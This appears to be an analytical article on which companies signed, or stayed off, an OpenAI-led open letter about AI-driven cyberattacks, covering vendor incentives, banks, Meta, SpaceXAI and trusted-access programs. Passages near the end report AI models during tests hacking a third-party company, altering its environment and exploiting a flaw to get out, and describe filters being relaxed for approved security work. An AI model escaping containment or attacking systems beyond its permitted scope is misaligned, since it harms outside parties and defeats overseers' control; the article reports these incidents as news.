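Ottenheimer published the most detailed case against the vendors on the day the letter appeared. He ranked 28 sectors by the gap between what the letter says about them and how many of their members signed. Five sectors at the top of his table had no independent signatories: utilities, healthcare, government, companies that secure industrial equipment, and companies that secure AI systems. The smallest gaps were for AI developers, established security companies and AI security startups. He concluded that the "signature density is the total inverse of the stated priority". In his view, the letter comes from companies selling what it recommends, joined by a few of their customers, and its real audience is buyers.

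Smith, writing five days later, also thought the list "reads like a procurement catalog", with Mastercard, Visa and Capital One as the buyers. But he considered the diagnosis correct and did not think anyone had written it in bad faith. He complained that the warning and the sales pitch "arrived in the same envelope", so a customer who noticed only one of them would pay too much.

The pattern Ottenheimer found is real, but he overstates it. He writes that no signatory came from the three groups the letter describes as being at risk: hospitals, water plants and internet infrastructure. This is true of hospitals and water plants, but his own table lists Deutsche Telekom, Lumen, Cloudflare, Akamai and F5 under internet infrastructure. The table's AI security row is also less empty than it looks, because Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, SentinelOne, Cisco and F5 all signed, and each, as Ottenheimer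 notes, had bought an AI security company.

His post ends by recommending an alternative, an open-source program called Wirken. It sits between an organization and whatever AI model it uses, so that the organization keeps control of passwords, permissions and activity logs. Ottenheimer argues that a water utility could run it today without applying to an AI developer for approval. He does not mention that he made it, though in an earlier flyingpenguin post, *Why I Replaced OpenClaw*, he called Wirken "the secure alternative I just built". ecosyste.ms' *Wirken* (2026), a public record of the project, also links the software to him through its homepage, which is on an ottenheimer.app address, and its name, which honors Gebruder Ottenheimer, a weaving mill in Württemberg.

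Wirken is free, so Ottenheimer does not profit from licenses, though wider use could still help his reputation. His stake matters when judging his recommendation and his row of absent AI security companies, where he includes Wirken without saying whose it is. It does not affect whether Dragos or a hospital signed, which anyone can check against the list. He also criticizes OpenAI for prescribing a remedy that it supplies, but he does the same by recommending Wirken. Wirken would not fully replace what the signatories propose, because it can control and record what an AI agent does, but the utility would still need to get a capable model from another source.

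### Daybreak's partner program

The best evidence for a commercial motive is the resale of AI developers' models, which Ottenheimer barely discusses. He calls the vendors the developers' "sales channel" but names no company that resells a developer's models. OpenAI had named some on August 10, seventeen days before the letter, when *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced the expansion of OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

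Under the program, an approved security company or consultancy can build OpenAI's restricted cyber models into its own products and services. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more closely supervised jobs, such as simulated attacks on a customer's systems. Customers never get direct access to the models. The partner agrees on the limits of each job with the customer, runs the models and reviews the results, under safeguards that can include identity checks, logging and human oversight. OpenAI invites interested customers to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team.

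OpenAI named 16 partners, and 14 of them signed the letter. All seven technology partners signed: Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. So did Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, IBM, KPMG, PwC and the security firm SpecterOps. Ottenheimer lists the other two, the consultancy EY and the security firm NCC Group, as absent.

Several partners have confirmed the relationship themselves. Sophos did so in its post about signing, where it also mentions that it is part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI's announcement includes endorsements from Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, and DJ Sampath, a senior vice president at Cisco. Sampath said Cisco was still "exploring how to integrate" the models. Palo Alto Networks said in August that it would use the models inside customers' systems, according to SiliconANGLE.

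The letter's wording closely matches this arrangement. It asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI and authorized testing "through trusted security providers and partners", and to fund cyber defense for essential services that cannot afford it. A government that did both might pay a Daybreak partner to run OpenAI's models for a hospital. The wording would also cover a vendor that used Anthropic's models or neither company's. Going through a provider makes practical sense, because few small hospitals have anyone who could run such a model safely. Still, many of the signatories had just begun to sell the kind of service they were asking governments to expand.

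But "sales channel" does not describe most of the vendors. OpenAI named only seven of the 41 as partners, and none of the 15 young AI companies, although it presented its list as examples and may have more partners. Some of those young companies could lose business to OpenAI, whose models also find and fix software flaws.

The other financial links that Ottenheimer cites are weaker evidence. Outtake, one of the young companies, has OpenAI as a customer and raised $40 million in January from investors including Satya Nadella and Nikesh Arora, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Socket, Calif and Trail of Bits received grants under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. These ties show that many of the signatories already knew one another, which helps explain how OpenAI could gather so many names, but they do not show that anyone signed for money.

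### The vendors that did not sign

Ottenheimer's own table lists Rapid7, Qualys, Tanium, Huntress, Arctic Wolf and Netskope as absent, which contradicts his claim that the companies selling security were the only group to sign "unanimously". He may have meant only the sellers in restricted-access programs, since the claim comes in a passage about those programs. But the claim would still be wrong, because the security companies iVerify and Semgrep had joined OpenAI's program and did not sign.

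Sellers signed at a high rate by one measure. In Ottenheimer's two rows for established security companies and AI startups, 29 of the 40 companies he names signed, compared with 6 of 20 banks. However, he lists other security companies in separate rows. Adding the specialists in industrial security, AI security and vulnerability testing, and leaving out Wirken, brings the totals to 33 signed and 33 absent. His claim of "near-complete coverage" is wrong, although neither ratio is strong evidence because he chose the absentees by hand.

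The most surprising absences are the industrial specialists Dragos, Claroty and Nozomi Networks. They protect the control systems that run pumps, turbines and production lines, including those in the water plants that the signatories say are in danger. The letter asks security companies to work with the manufacturers of such equipment on patches and interim guidance, which these three are better placed to do than most of the vendors that signed. They would also have had a strong reason to sign if the letter were simply a sales pitch, because it tells governments to spend money on their customers.

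None of these three is on the 128-name list, nor are Rapid7, Qualys, Tanium, Huntress or Arctic Wolf. Some of the eight may have signed as the list grew past 200, but as of early September the press had not reported that any did.

Vendors may have signed because they know the threat or hope to profit, but neither reason explains why similar vendors did not sign. Tenable signed, while Qualys and Rapid7, its closest rivals in vulnerability scanning, did not. All three know the threat about equally well and would gain if customers followed the letter's advice to fix their worst weaknesses first. Disagreement with the warning is probably not the reason either, at least for Viakoo and Noma Security, two vendors that did not sign but whose executives commented. Viakoo's John Gallagher accepts the warning, and Diana Kelley, Noma's security chief, told SiliconANGLE that AI agents make old weaknesses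 considerably more dangerous by finding flaws that people missed and combining known attacks at machine speed.

An existing relationship with OpenAI seems to predict a vendor's signature better. Fourteen of OpenAI's 16 named partners signed, compared with about half of the security companies in Ottenheimer's table. OpenAI may have asked the companies it already worked with because it could reach their staff quickly. Partners also had more to gain from the letter than other vendors did. The list does not show which explanation is correct, but under either one, the high number of vendors on it reflects OpenAI's business contacts more than the security industry's opinion.

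Smith advises customers to judge a vendor's signature when their contract comes up for renewal by asking for the three measurements that the letter recommends: reach, speed of containment and whether fixes work. On reach, they would ask what share of the vendor's customers use its AI defenses, and at what extra cost. On speed, they would ask how long it typically takes to contain an attack, how long it takes in the slowest 5% of cases, and how that compares with last year. On fixes, they would ask how many failed when the vendor first tested them. Smith would also ask how much of the vendor's own product a model wrote, and who reviewed that code.

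He goes too far in saying every signatory has endorsed all of these questions. The letter mentions the three measurements but does not tell vendors to publish the results or reveal their prices. The questions are still useful, because a vendor that signed mainly for publicity would find them hard to answer. One concerns the places the letter is supposed to help: what would the vendor's program cost a 200-bed rural hospital, and how many such hospitals have enrolled?

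## Banks, payment firms and carmakers

Most of these companies buy security products rather than sell them, and a bank that signs is supporting advice that will cost it money. These companies' signatures are therefore some of the best evidence that the letter was more than a sales document.

Of the 128 names on the list, 20 are financial firms and one is a carmaker. The table shows them alongside well-known companies that are not on the list.

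| Type | Signed | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | BBVA, Capital One, Citi, Fifth Third Bank, Nationwide Building Society, U.S. Bank | JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, HSBC, Lloyds |
| Payments and market infrastructure | Block, The Clearing House, DTCC, FIS, Fiserv, Mastercard, Visa | American Express, PayPal, Stripe |
| Insurance | Marsh, Zurich | Chubb, AIG, Munich Re, Aon |
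| Investment firms | Advent International, Citadel, ExodusPoint | BlackRock, Blackstone, KKR |
| Brokerage and credit data | Robinhood, TransUnion | Equifax, Experian |
| Carmakers | General Motors | Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Tesla |

Citi is the only one of the four largest US banks to have signed. The payments industry is better represented. Visa and Mastercard, which run the biggest card networks in the West, both signed, as did FIS and Fiserv, which supply the software that many smaller banks run on. In the table on flyingpenguin, 8 of 18 payment and market infrastructure companies signed, a larger share than among the banks. Only 2 of 14 insurance companies and 1 of 10 carmakers did. The non-signers in the table were hand-picked, so the smaller differences between industries mean little.

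Some of the absent banks partly own companies that signed the letter. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are among the large banks that own The Clearing House, which moves payments between US banks. The financial firms that use DTCC to settle US securities trades also own it. This suggests that the absent banks had no strong objection to the text, though the managers of both companies may have signed without asking their owners.

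Any of the absentees could have joined later. The Australian trade publication IDM, in *NAB (Un)joins Global Cyber Defence Call*, counted 156 names a few days after the letter came out, and Smith later reported more than 200. Neither names a bank, payment firm or carmaker among the additions. IDM confirms that National Australia Bank's name came off the list after two days, and neither the bank nor OpenAI would explain why.

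### Buyers that also sell

Like Smith, Ottenheimer labels such companies "buyers", but the label is only partly true for several of them. In 2024, Mastercard bought Recorded Future, a large threat intelligence company, and Visa bought Featurespace, which uses AI to detect payment fraud. FIS and Fiserv sell fraud protection along with their banking software, and TransUnion sells identity checks. Advent, a private equity firm, bought the security company Forescout in 2020, and Forescout is on Ottenheimer's list of absent vendors.

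Zurich sells insurance against cyberattacks, and Marsh arranges such policies for its clients. A warning about a wave of attacks is good advertising for both, although Zurich would have to pay more claims if the attacks happened. Ottenheimer points out that insurers hold the loss data that the letter never cites. Zurich and Marsh could have made the forecast much more convincing by publishing some of their data.

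Without these eight companies, twelve financial firms remain: the six banks, DTCC, The Clearing House, Block, Robinhood, Citadel and ExodusPoint. Together with General Motors, they make up about a tenth of the 128 names. The letter therefore had some support from companies with nothing obvious to sell, but their share is small for a document whose first set of requests is addressed to every organization.

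### Why a bank might sign

The financial signatories seem to have said almost nothing about their reasons for signing. SiliconANGLE named four of them and TechInformed mentioned "major banks", but neither quoted one. Even *Tech Giants Call for Cybersecurity Consortium to Deal with AI Threats*, an article in the payments trade publication PaymentsJournal, did not mention that any payment company had signed. Any account of their motives is therefore inference, though some of it rests on documented facts.

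Alarm about AI does not explain why some banks signed the letter and others did not. Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, said in September that worries about AI had set off a wave of cyber defense fixes across the business world, according to *Citi CEO Says Companies Scrambling to Launch AI Cyber Defenses* (PYMNTS, 2026). JPMorgan did not sign, although its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had said in July of Anthropic's most capable cyber model that "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos" (Almazora, 2026, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*).

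A bank also depends on systems it cannot repair. Its payments pass through card networks and clearing systems, and its staff use software from Microsoft, Oracle and many smaller suppliers. PaymentsJournal noted that Mythos had reportedly found thousands of unknown critical vulnerabilities, some in the financial sector, and that organizations increasingly cannot build adequate defenses alone. Much of the letter is addressed to technology suppliers, so a bank can press them to do better by signing it. Smith thinks so many organizations signed because it was free.

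Early access to models is another possible motive. The letter's request for wider trusted access specifically mentions "critical infrastructure supply chains", and the US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure. Banks want this access. Anthropic left almost all British financial institutions out when it expanded Project Glasswing to 200 organizations, according to the news digest The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access*. Nine British banks, including HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide, then turned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

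Of those three, however, only Nationwide is on the 128-name list. Only Citi and U.S. Bank signed out of the seven American banks that OpenAI had named in April as users of its restricted models. Whether a bank wanted or had access is therefore a poor predictor of whether it signed.

### Why a bank might stay away

The banks and payment companies that did not sign do not appear to have publicly explained why either. The best-documented alternative to signing was the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group that JPMorgan had helped found with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes the group's biggest goal as changing how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

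By early August, Dimon was using the Alliance as the base for a broader coalition on AI risk. According to Almazora, citing Reuters, he had personally called the heads of large banks and technology companies. More than 40 companies from banking, energy, utilities, telecommunications and transportation had joined the effort since July. They wanted a shared understanding of how companies use AI, what risks it brings and what safeguards it needs, and planned to coordinate with federal regulators. Banks were running a separate project to test frontier models for security vulnerabilities.

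Three weeks before OpenAI published its letter, JPMorgan was recruiting for an overlapping effort and had reached the energy companies and utilities missing from OpenAI's list. That effort continued after the letter, and on September 29 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it had added members and involved more chief executives.

The two efforts were compatible. The letter asks governments to strengthen "existing government and industry channels", which describes the Alliance well, and Mastercard supported both. But Dimon was leading his coalition, so he had more reason than an ordinary member to keep JPMorgan's name off a competitor's letter. This may plausibly explain JPMorgan's absence, but there is no evidence that it does. The explanation is weaker for PayPal or Stripe, which nobody has reported as members.

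Lawyers may also have advised against signing. The letter tells every organization to treat cyber defense like "an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". That is a demanding standard for a regulated company to endorse in public. If a signatory bank suffered a breach a year later, a regulator or a customer's lawyer could quote the sentence to show that the bank knew how urgently it should have acted. Smith thinks such letters are useful because they create "a public position people can be held to eighteen months later", but a bank's lawyers might see that as a risk.

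Capital One signed despite having been penalized for a data breach. Ottenheimer recounts on flyingpenguin that the bank paid $80 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, over a 2019 breach of 106 million records. No public record shows a bank declining to sign on legal advice, but companies rarely publish such advice, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none did.

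A bank might also have been reluctant to endorse companies it pays. At an event in November, Dimon compared using frontier models against cyber threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists" (also reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections*, 2026). John Gallagher of Viakoo had made almost the same comparison when the letter came out. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, reports that the heads of two other large banks said privately that they too resented paying AI developers to fix weaknesses the developers' models had exposed. One chief executive said his bank had moved to cheaper models for nearly everything except fixing these weaknesses.

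The resentment is well documented, but its timing makes it uncertain evidence about August. Dimon spoke more than two months after the letter, and a few days after a serious outage at JPMorgan. By early December, banks were also preparing for large new costs. 董 cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that rebuilding their systems quickly would cost banks worldwide $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly transition. An executive at a large US bank expected the upgrades to cost more than AI would save through higher productivity. Some of this anger may not have existed when OpenAI was collecting signatures, and the two unnamed bank chiefs could run banks that signed.

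Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the complaints by saying his company had taken steps that were good for safety but commercially costly, including delaying the release of Mythos to allow more defensive work. The delay gave defenders more time but does not settle who should pay for the repairs.

### General Motors

General Motors is the only carmaker among the 128 signatories, although some reports on the letter referred to carmakers in the plural. Besides the four in the table, Ottenheimer lists Stellantis, BMW, Mercedes, Hyundai and Rivian as absent. Jaguar Land Rover is also missing, although a cyberattack stopped its production for about five weeks in 2025.

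General Motors had good reasons to worry about attacks. A carmaker relies on a long chain of suppliers and on industrial control systems in its factories, the two weaknesses that Ottenheimer identifies in the sector. It also writes software for its cars, so the letter's advice on checking AI-generated code applies to its products as well as its offices. But Ford and Toyota are in the same position and did not sign. Because General Motors was the only carmaker to sign, a personal contact with the organizers would be as good an explanation as anything about the industry.

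Tesla's absence is easier to explain, though this too is inference. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and has sued OpenAI. He had little reason to support a letter that OpenAI led, and the company may not have asked him to sign.

General Motors signed the letter but did not leave AI policy to the developers. In November it joined JPMorgan and the drug company Pfizer in seeking a bigger say for businesses that use AI (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

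## Meta and xAI, the AI developers that did not sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the letter, but Meta and xAI, two of their biggest American competitors in training advanced models, did not. *'A wave of AI attacks on critical infrastructure is coming'*, published by the Israeli news site Ynetnews, notes this in one sentence: "Notably absent from the list of signatories are Meta and Elon Musk's xAI." The article gives no reason and quotes neither company. It includes a photograph of Musk with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, with a caption that ends "Not everyone shares the concern".

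The article doesn't fully support the caption. Google and Amazon's cloud business both signed the letter, so two of the four men pictured have ties to companies that endorsed the warning. The article cites no statements by Musk or Zuckerberg about AI-enabled attacks.

Other accounts contain even less about the two companies. On flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer listed Meta and xAI among the absent frontier developers, along with Nvidia, Apple, Mistral and Cohere, but did not discuss Meta or xAI further. The Irish Times mentioned that a Meta model had broken into another organization during a test, but not that Meta was missing from the list of signatories. Neither company seems to have publicly explained its absence. The explanations below are therefore conjecture, though some fit the evidence better than others.

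Neither company seems to have signed later. Smith counted more than 200 names by September 1 and mentions neither Meta nor xAI. No full copy of the longer list has been found, so either company could have signed late, but that would probably have made the news.

### The company formerly called xAI

xAI had changed its name before the August 2026 letter. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced on February 2, 2026, that it had bought xAI (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, in what *How Elon Musk rewrote SpaceX’s story* (Tully, 2026) called the greatest stock market debut in history. On July 6 the AI business announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns X, according to Gizmodo.

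Ynet was therefore using a name about seven weeks out of date. Later reports often name only the parent company. CyberScoop's *Virginia, Oregon hit SpaceX with fresh lawsuits over Grok-created CSAM* (2026), for example, covers suits against SpaceX and Musk over sexual images that people made with Grok. The 128-name list does not contain xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX, so the finding is the same whichever name is used.

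After the merger, SpaceX could have signed as a possible victim as well as an AI developer, because its Starlink satellites provide internet access, which is part of the infrastructure that the signatories say is at risk. Its lawyers may have been cautious about public statements because it had been a listed company for only about ten weeks when the letter came out. That is a guess, and such caution would have to be specific to newly listed companies, since Microsoft, Google's parent company and many other listed firms signed.

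### Meta and open-weight models

Meta is known for its open-weight Llama models. A company that gives models away might see the letter's request for more trusted access programs as the wrong remedy, or as a first step toward rules that would make open releases harder.

Five weeks earlier, on July 24, Meta had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an AI industry open letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and dozens of others signed at the same time, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter and that 235 companies had signed it. He thought it was meant to prevent the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently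 safe either, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

SpaceXAI supported open models too. On July 27 it became a founding member of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, along with more than 25 other companies. Nvidia called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argued that cyber defenders who cannot inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines will respond too slowly when speed matters most.

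The attack on Hugging Face gave Nvidia's side a good example. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, so the company used open models on its own systems. A trusted access program could spare approved defenders such refusals, but they would have to get approval first, ideally before an attack starts, while open models require no approval. Meta and xAI had therefore just backed a different way for defenders to get AI, which is the best-documented reason either might have had for disliking the August letter.

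A company's position on open-weight models is still not a very good predictor of whether it signed the cyber defense letter. Google and OpenAI joined the open-weight letter within days of its publication, although both sell mostly closed models. On July 25, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature. A month later, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face all signed the cyber defense letter.

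Little in the letter's text gave Meta and xAI a reason not to sign. The letter asks governments to expand trusted access, but the same sentence asks them to "broaden access to defensive capabilities for other defenders". It also recommends "capable, lower-cost models" for routine work, a description that fits many open models. A supporter of open weights could sign it without contradicting the July letter.

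Among AI developers, Anthropic differed most from Meta on open weights. It had not signed the July letter by July 27. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because developers cannot recall or update them after release. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the August letter, although they had disagreed about the July one.

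Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Business models may also explain who signed the cyber defense letter better than any principle about openness does. The four developers that signed all had something to sell to customers who followed the letter's advice, whereas Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is among the participants that Ottenheimer says OpenAI and Anthropic named in April for their restricted-access programs. If Meta and SpaceXAI had signed, they would have been asking governments to support something that their competitors sell and they do not.

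This explanation also has exceptions, such as Nvidia, which had early access to both developers' restricted models and did not sign. But it fits the pattern among security vendors, where OpenAI's existing partners signed at a much higher rate than other companies.

The companies that OpenAI approached in advance may also have seen a draft with the stronger request that Axios reported, about model access during major attacks. Ynetnews describes a similar request but may have relied on Axios. If a draft did contain this request, a developer had more reason to hesitate, because signing would have meant endorsing a specific duty to give others access to its best model in an emergency. There is no evidence that Meta or SpaceXAI saw any draft.

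### Meta's own accident

On August 5, about three weeks before the letter, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says that Irregular, a company that tests models for Meta, had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment.

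CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called the breach the third such case in recent weeks, after those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Its explanation supports the account that staff mistakenly connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and counts against Crellin's statement that the models broke out.

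Meta might not have wanted to lecture others about security so soon afterward. It was also still investigating, and lawyers often tell companies to say as little as possible during an investigation.

This explanation doesn't account for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had at least as much reason to stay quiet but still signed. OpenAI's models had found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, which is more alarming than a contractor's mistake, and Anthropic had disclosed three breaches to Meta's one. If anything, Meta's accident was a reason to sign, because the letter would have let the company appear among the defenders too.

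### Meta and the government's model reviews

Meta had also been slow to join an earlier safety arrangement. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary government review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. Someone who sees Meta as reluctant to accept safety measures could cite both the June delay and its absence from the August letter as examples.

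However, the June episode looks more like a negotiation than a refusal. Hale's headline quotes a hope of signing soon, which implies that the two sides were talking. In early August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a newly finalized framework for voluntary cybersecurity tests. Claims Journal reported that officials also told developers that open-weight models, including Llama, would be exempt. The exemption removed one reason Meta might have had to resist the tests, at least for its open-weight models.

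Slow legal review might explain why Meta's name was missing on August 27, when OpenAI published the letter, but not why there is still no sign of it months later. Meta was among the first companies to sign the open-weight letter, so it can act quickly when a text suits its business. An open letter also needs much less study than an agreement to hand over unreleased models to the government.

### Musk and OpenAI

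Personal hostility is the obvious explanation for SpaceXAI's absence. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, started xAI as a competitor in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. To support the letter, he would have had to put his company's name on a page OpenAI hosts, under a text OpenAI had promoted. After the first days, he would also have had to ask OpenAI for approval. It is hard to imagine him asking, or OpenAI being eager to invite him.

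Musk's quarrel did not extend to Anthropic, one of the leading signatories. In May, he said he had spent much of a week with senior people there and come away impressed. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) quotes him as saying, "No one set off my evil detector." He then agreed to lease Colossus 1, a data center his company no longer needed for training, to Anthropic. By the time of the letter, Anthropic was therefore his customer as well as his competitor. This makes it less likely that he did not sign because he disliked the signatories as a group, and more likely that the problem was OpenAI.

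Competition with OpenAI alone would not explain SpaceXAI's absence, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI more directly and signed. Musk's dispute with OpenAI is more personal and has gone to court. The absence of other companies linked to Musk fits this explanation. Tesla did not sign, and Ottenheimer lists the coding tool Cursor as absent, although its competitors Cognition, Replit and Lovable signed. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX had begun the process of buying Cursor before the summer. This support is weak because only one carmaker signed, and several other companies that make tools for programmers, such as GitLab, were also absent.

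Musk, however, was worried enough about AI to favor slowing it down, if the plaintiffs in a September lawsuit described his position correctly. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four developers, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

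So he probably did not think the letter's warning was exaggerated. He might have thought its remedy was too weak, because it does not include a slowdown. But according to the suit, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the same view, and their companies all signed. Someone can want AI development to slow down and also want hospitals to fix their software in the meantime.

Another possibility is that SpaceXAI did not have a model worth offering to defenders. Musk said in March that Grok needed to be "rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Gizmodo. But many of the companies that signed have no advanced models.

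### What the two companies did agree to

Meta and SpaceXAI both took part in other joint efforts in 2026, which helps test whether they avoid collective action on safety. The table compares them with the four developers that signed the cyber defense letter.

| Company | Open-weight letter, July | *Pacing the Frontier*, July (signed by individuals) | Cyber defense letter, August | White House commitments, December |
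|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed at the start | Chief scientist | Absent | Agreed |
| SpaceXAI or SpaceX | No report of a signature, but joined Nvidia's alliance | No report of a signature | Absent | Agreed |
| OpenAI | Joined within days | Chief scientist | Signed | Agreed |
| Google | Joined within days | A head of safety at Google DeepMind | Signed | Agreed |
| Anthropic | Had not signed by July 27 | Chief executive and several cofounders | Signed | Agreed |
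| Microsoft | Signed at the start | No report of a signature | Signed | Not among the six companies named |

The July letter shows that Meta is willing to sign a joint statement with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It is weak evidence about Meta's attitude to safety, because it opposed restrictions on a technology that Meta gives away.

*Pacing the Frontier* is more relevant. In this July statement, employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 of them had signed it by the day after its publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They mainly worried that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them, though the statement also came soon after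 the attack on Hugging Face.

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the statement as an individual, so his name does not commit Meta to anything. But unlike the cyber defense letter, the statement asks for something that could eventually limit what Meta may build. If Meta had a general policy against supporting collective safety measures, it would be odd for its chief scientist to support this one in public. Nolan names nobody from SpaceXAI among the signatories, but the article leaves out more than a thousand names.

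The two companies made their clearest commitment after the letter. On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

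Three of those six companies signed the August letter. The White House commitments are voluntary, but unlike the letter they have dates, and an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. Meta and SpaceX therefore accepted commitments that are harder to meet than the letter they did not sign, which one would not expect from companies that reject collective safety measures.

The December commitments are limited evidence of how Meta and SpaceX viewed the letter in August. A request from the president is much harder to turn down than one from a competitor, particularly for SpaceX, which depends heavily on government contracts. The companies' views may also have changed in those three months. The commitments cover a developer's own internal practices, while the letter is mostly about helping other organizations defend themselves, and a company could sincerely want the first without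 the second. As of December 5 the first deadline had not arrived, so Meta and SpaceX had agreed to the measures but might not have carried them out. According to CyberScoop, Virginia and Oregon allege in their suits that weak safeguards on Grok's images were a selling point, which is another reason not to give SpaceX too much credit.

Even so, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that Meta and SpaceX want nothing to do with collective safety measures. They may still have objected to this particular letter. SpaceXAI's most likely objection is that OpenAI led the effort, since Musk's company joined a group led by Nvidia and another, led by the White House, that included OpenAI. Meta's absence is harder to explain, because it had signed a letter alongside OpenAI in July and nothing in the August text conflicted with its support for open models. The best guess is that Meta had little to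 gain from promoting its competitors' programs, but it is also possible that OpenAI never asked it to sign.

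## Nvidia, Apple and others with early access to restricted models

Nvidia was in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted-access programs but did not sign the letter. Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, were among Anthropic's first partners and did not sign either. The letter asks governments to speed up the expansion of "trusted access programs", a kind of program these organizations had already joined. Their absence might suggest that they thought less of the idea than the companies running the programs did.

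A full comparison gives little support for that reading, since 13 of the 23 participants that OpenAI and Anthropic named in April 2026 signed. An organization's line of work is a better predictor of whether it signed than early access is.

### How the programs work

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its ordinary models have filters that block requests resembling an attack. These filters can also block defenders' requests, because a security team may have to exploit a flaw to find out how dangerous it is. The program relaxes the filters for people and organizations that OpenAI has approved.

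OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers to the program on August 10. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model for work such as reviewing code or analyzing malware, but the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained for security work, which refuse much less. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0% of them, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. This is OpenAI's own test, and it measures how often the models answer more than how well. Still, Blue approval makes almost no difference on these requests, so two members of the same program can have very different tools.

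Adults with an eligible paid account can apply for Blue if they pass an identity check and use a physical security key. By November, only organizations could get Red through the normal process, and the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, required another approval. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, what could go wrong and how much the work could strengthen other people's security. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They cannot pass their access on to customers, which is what the separate Daybreak partner program is for.

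Anthropic started with a smaller group, which received Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners besides Anthropic and mentioned more than 40 other organizations without naming them. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model. It said partners would share what they learned where they could.

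By June the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and each first had to meet its security requirements. It looked for organizations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

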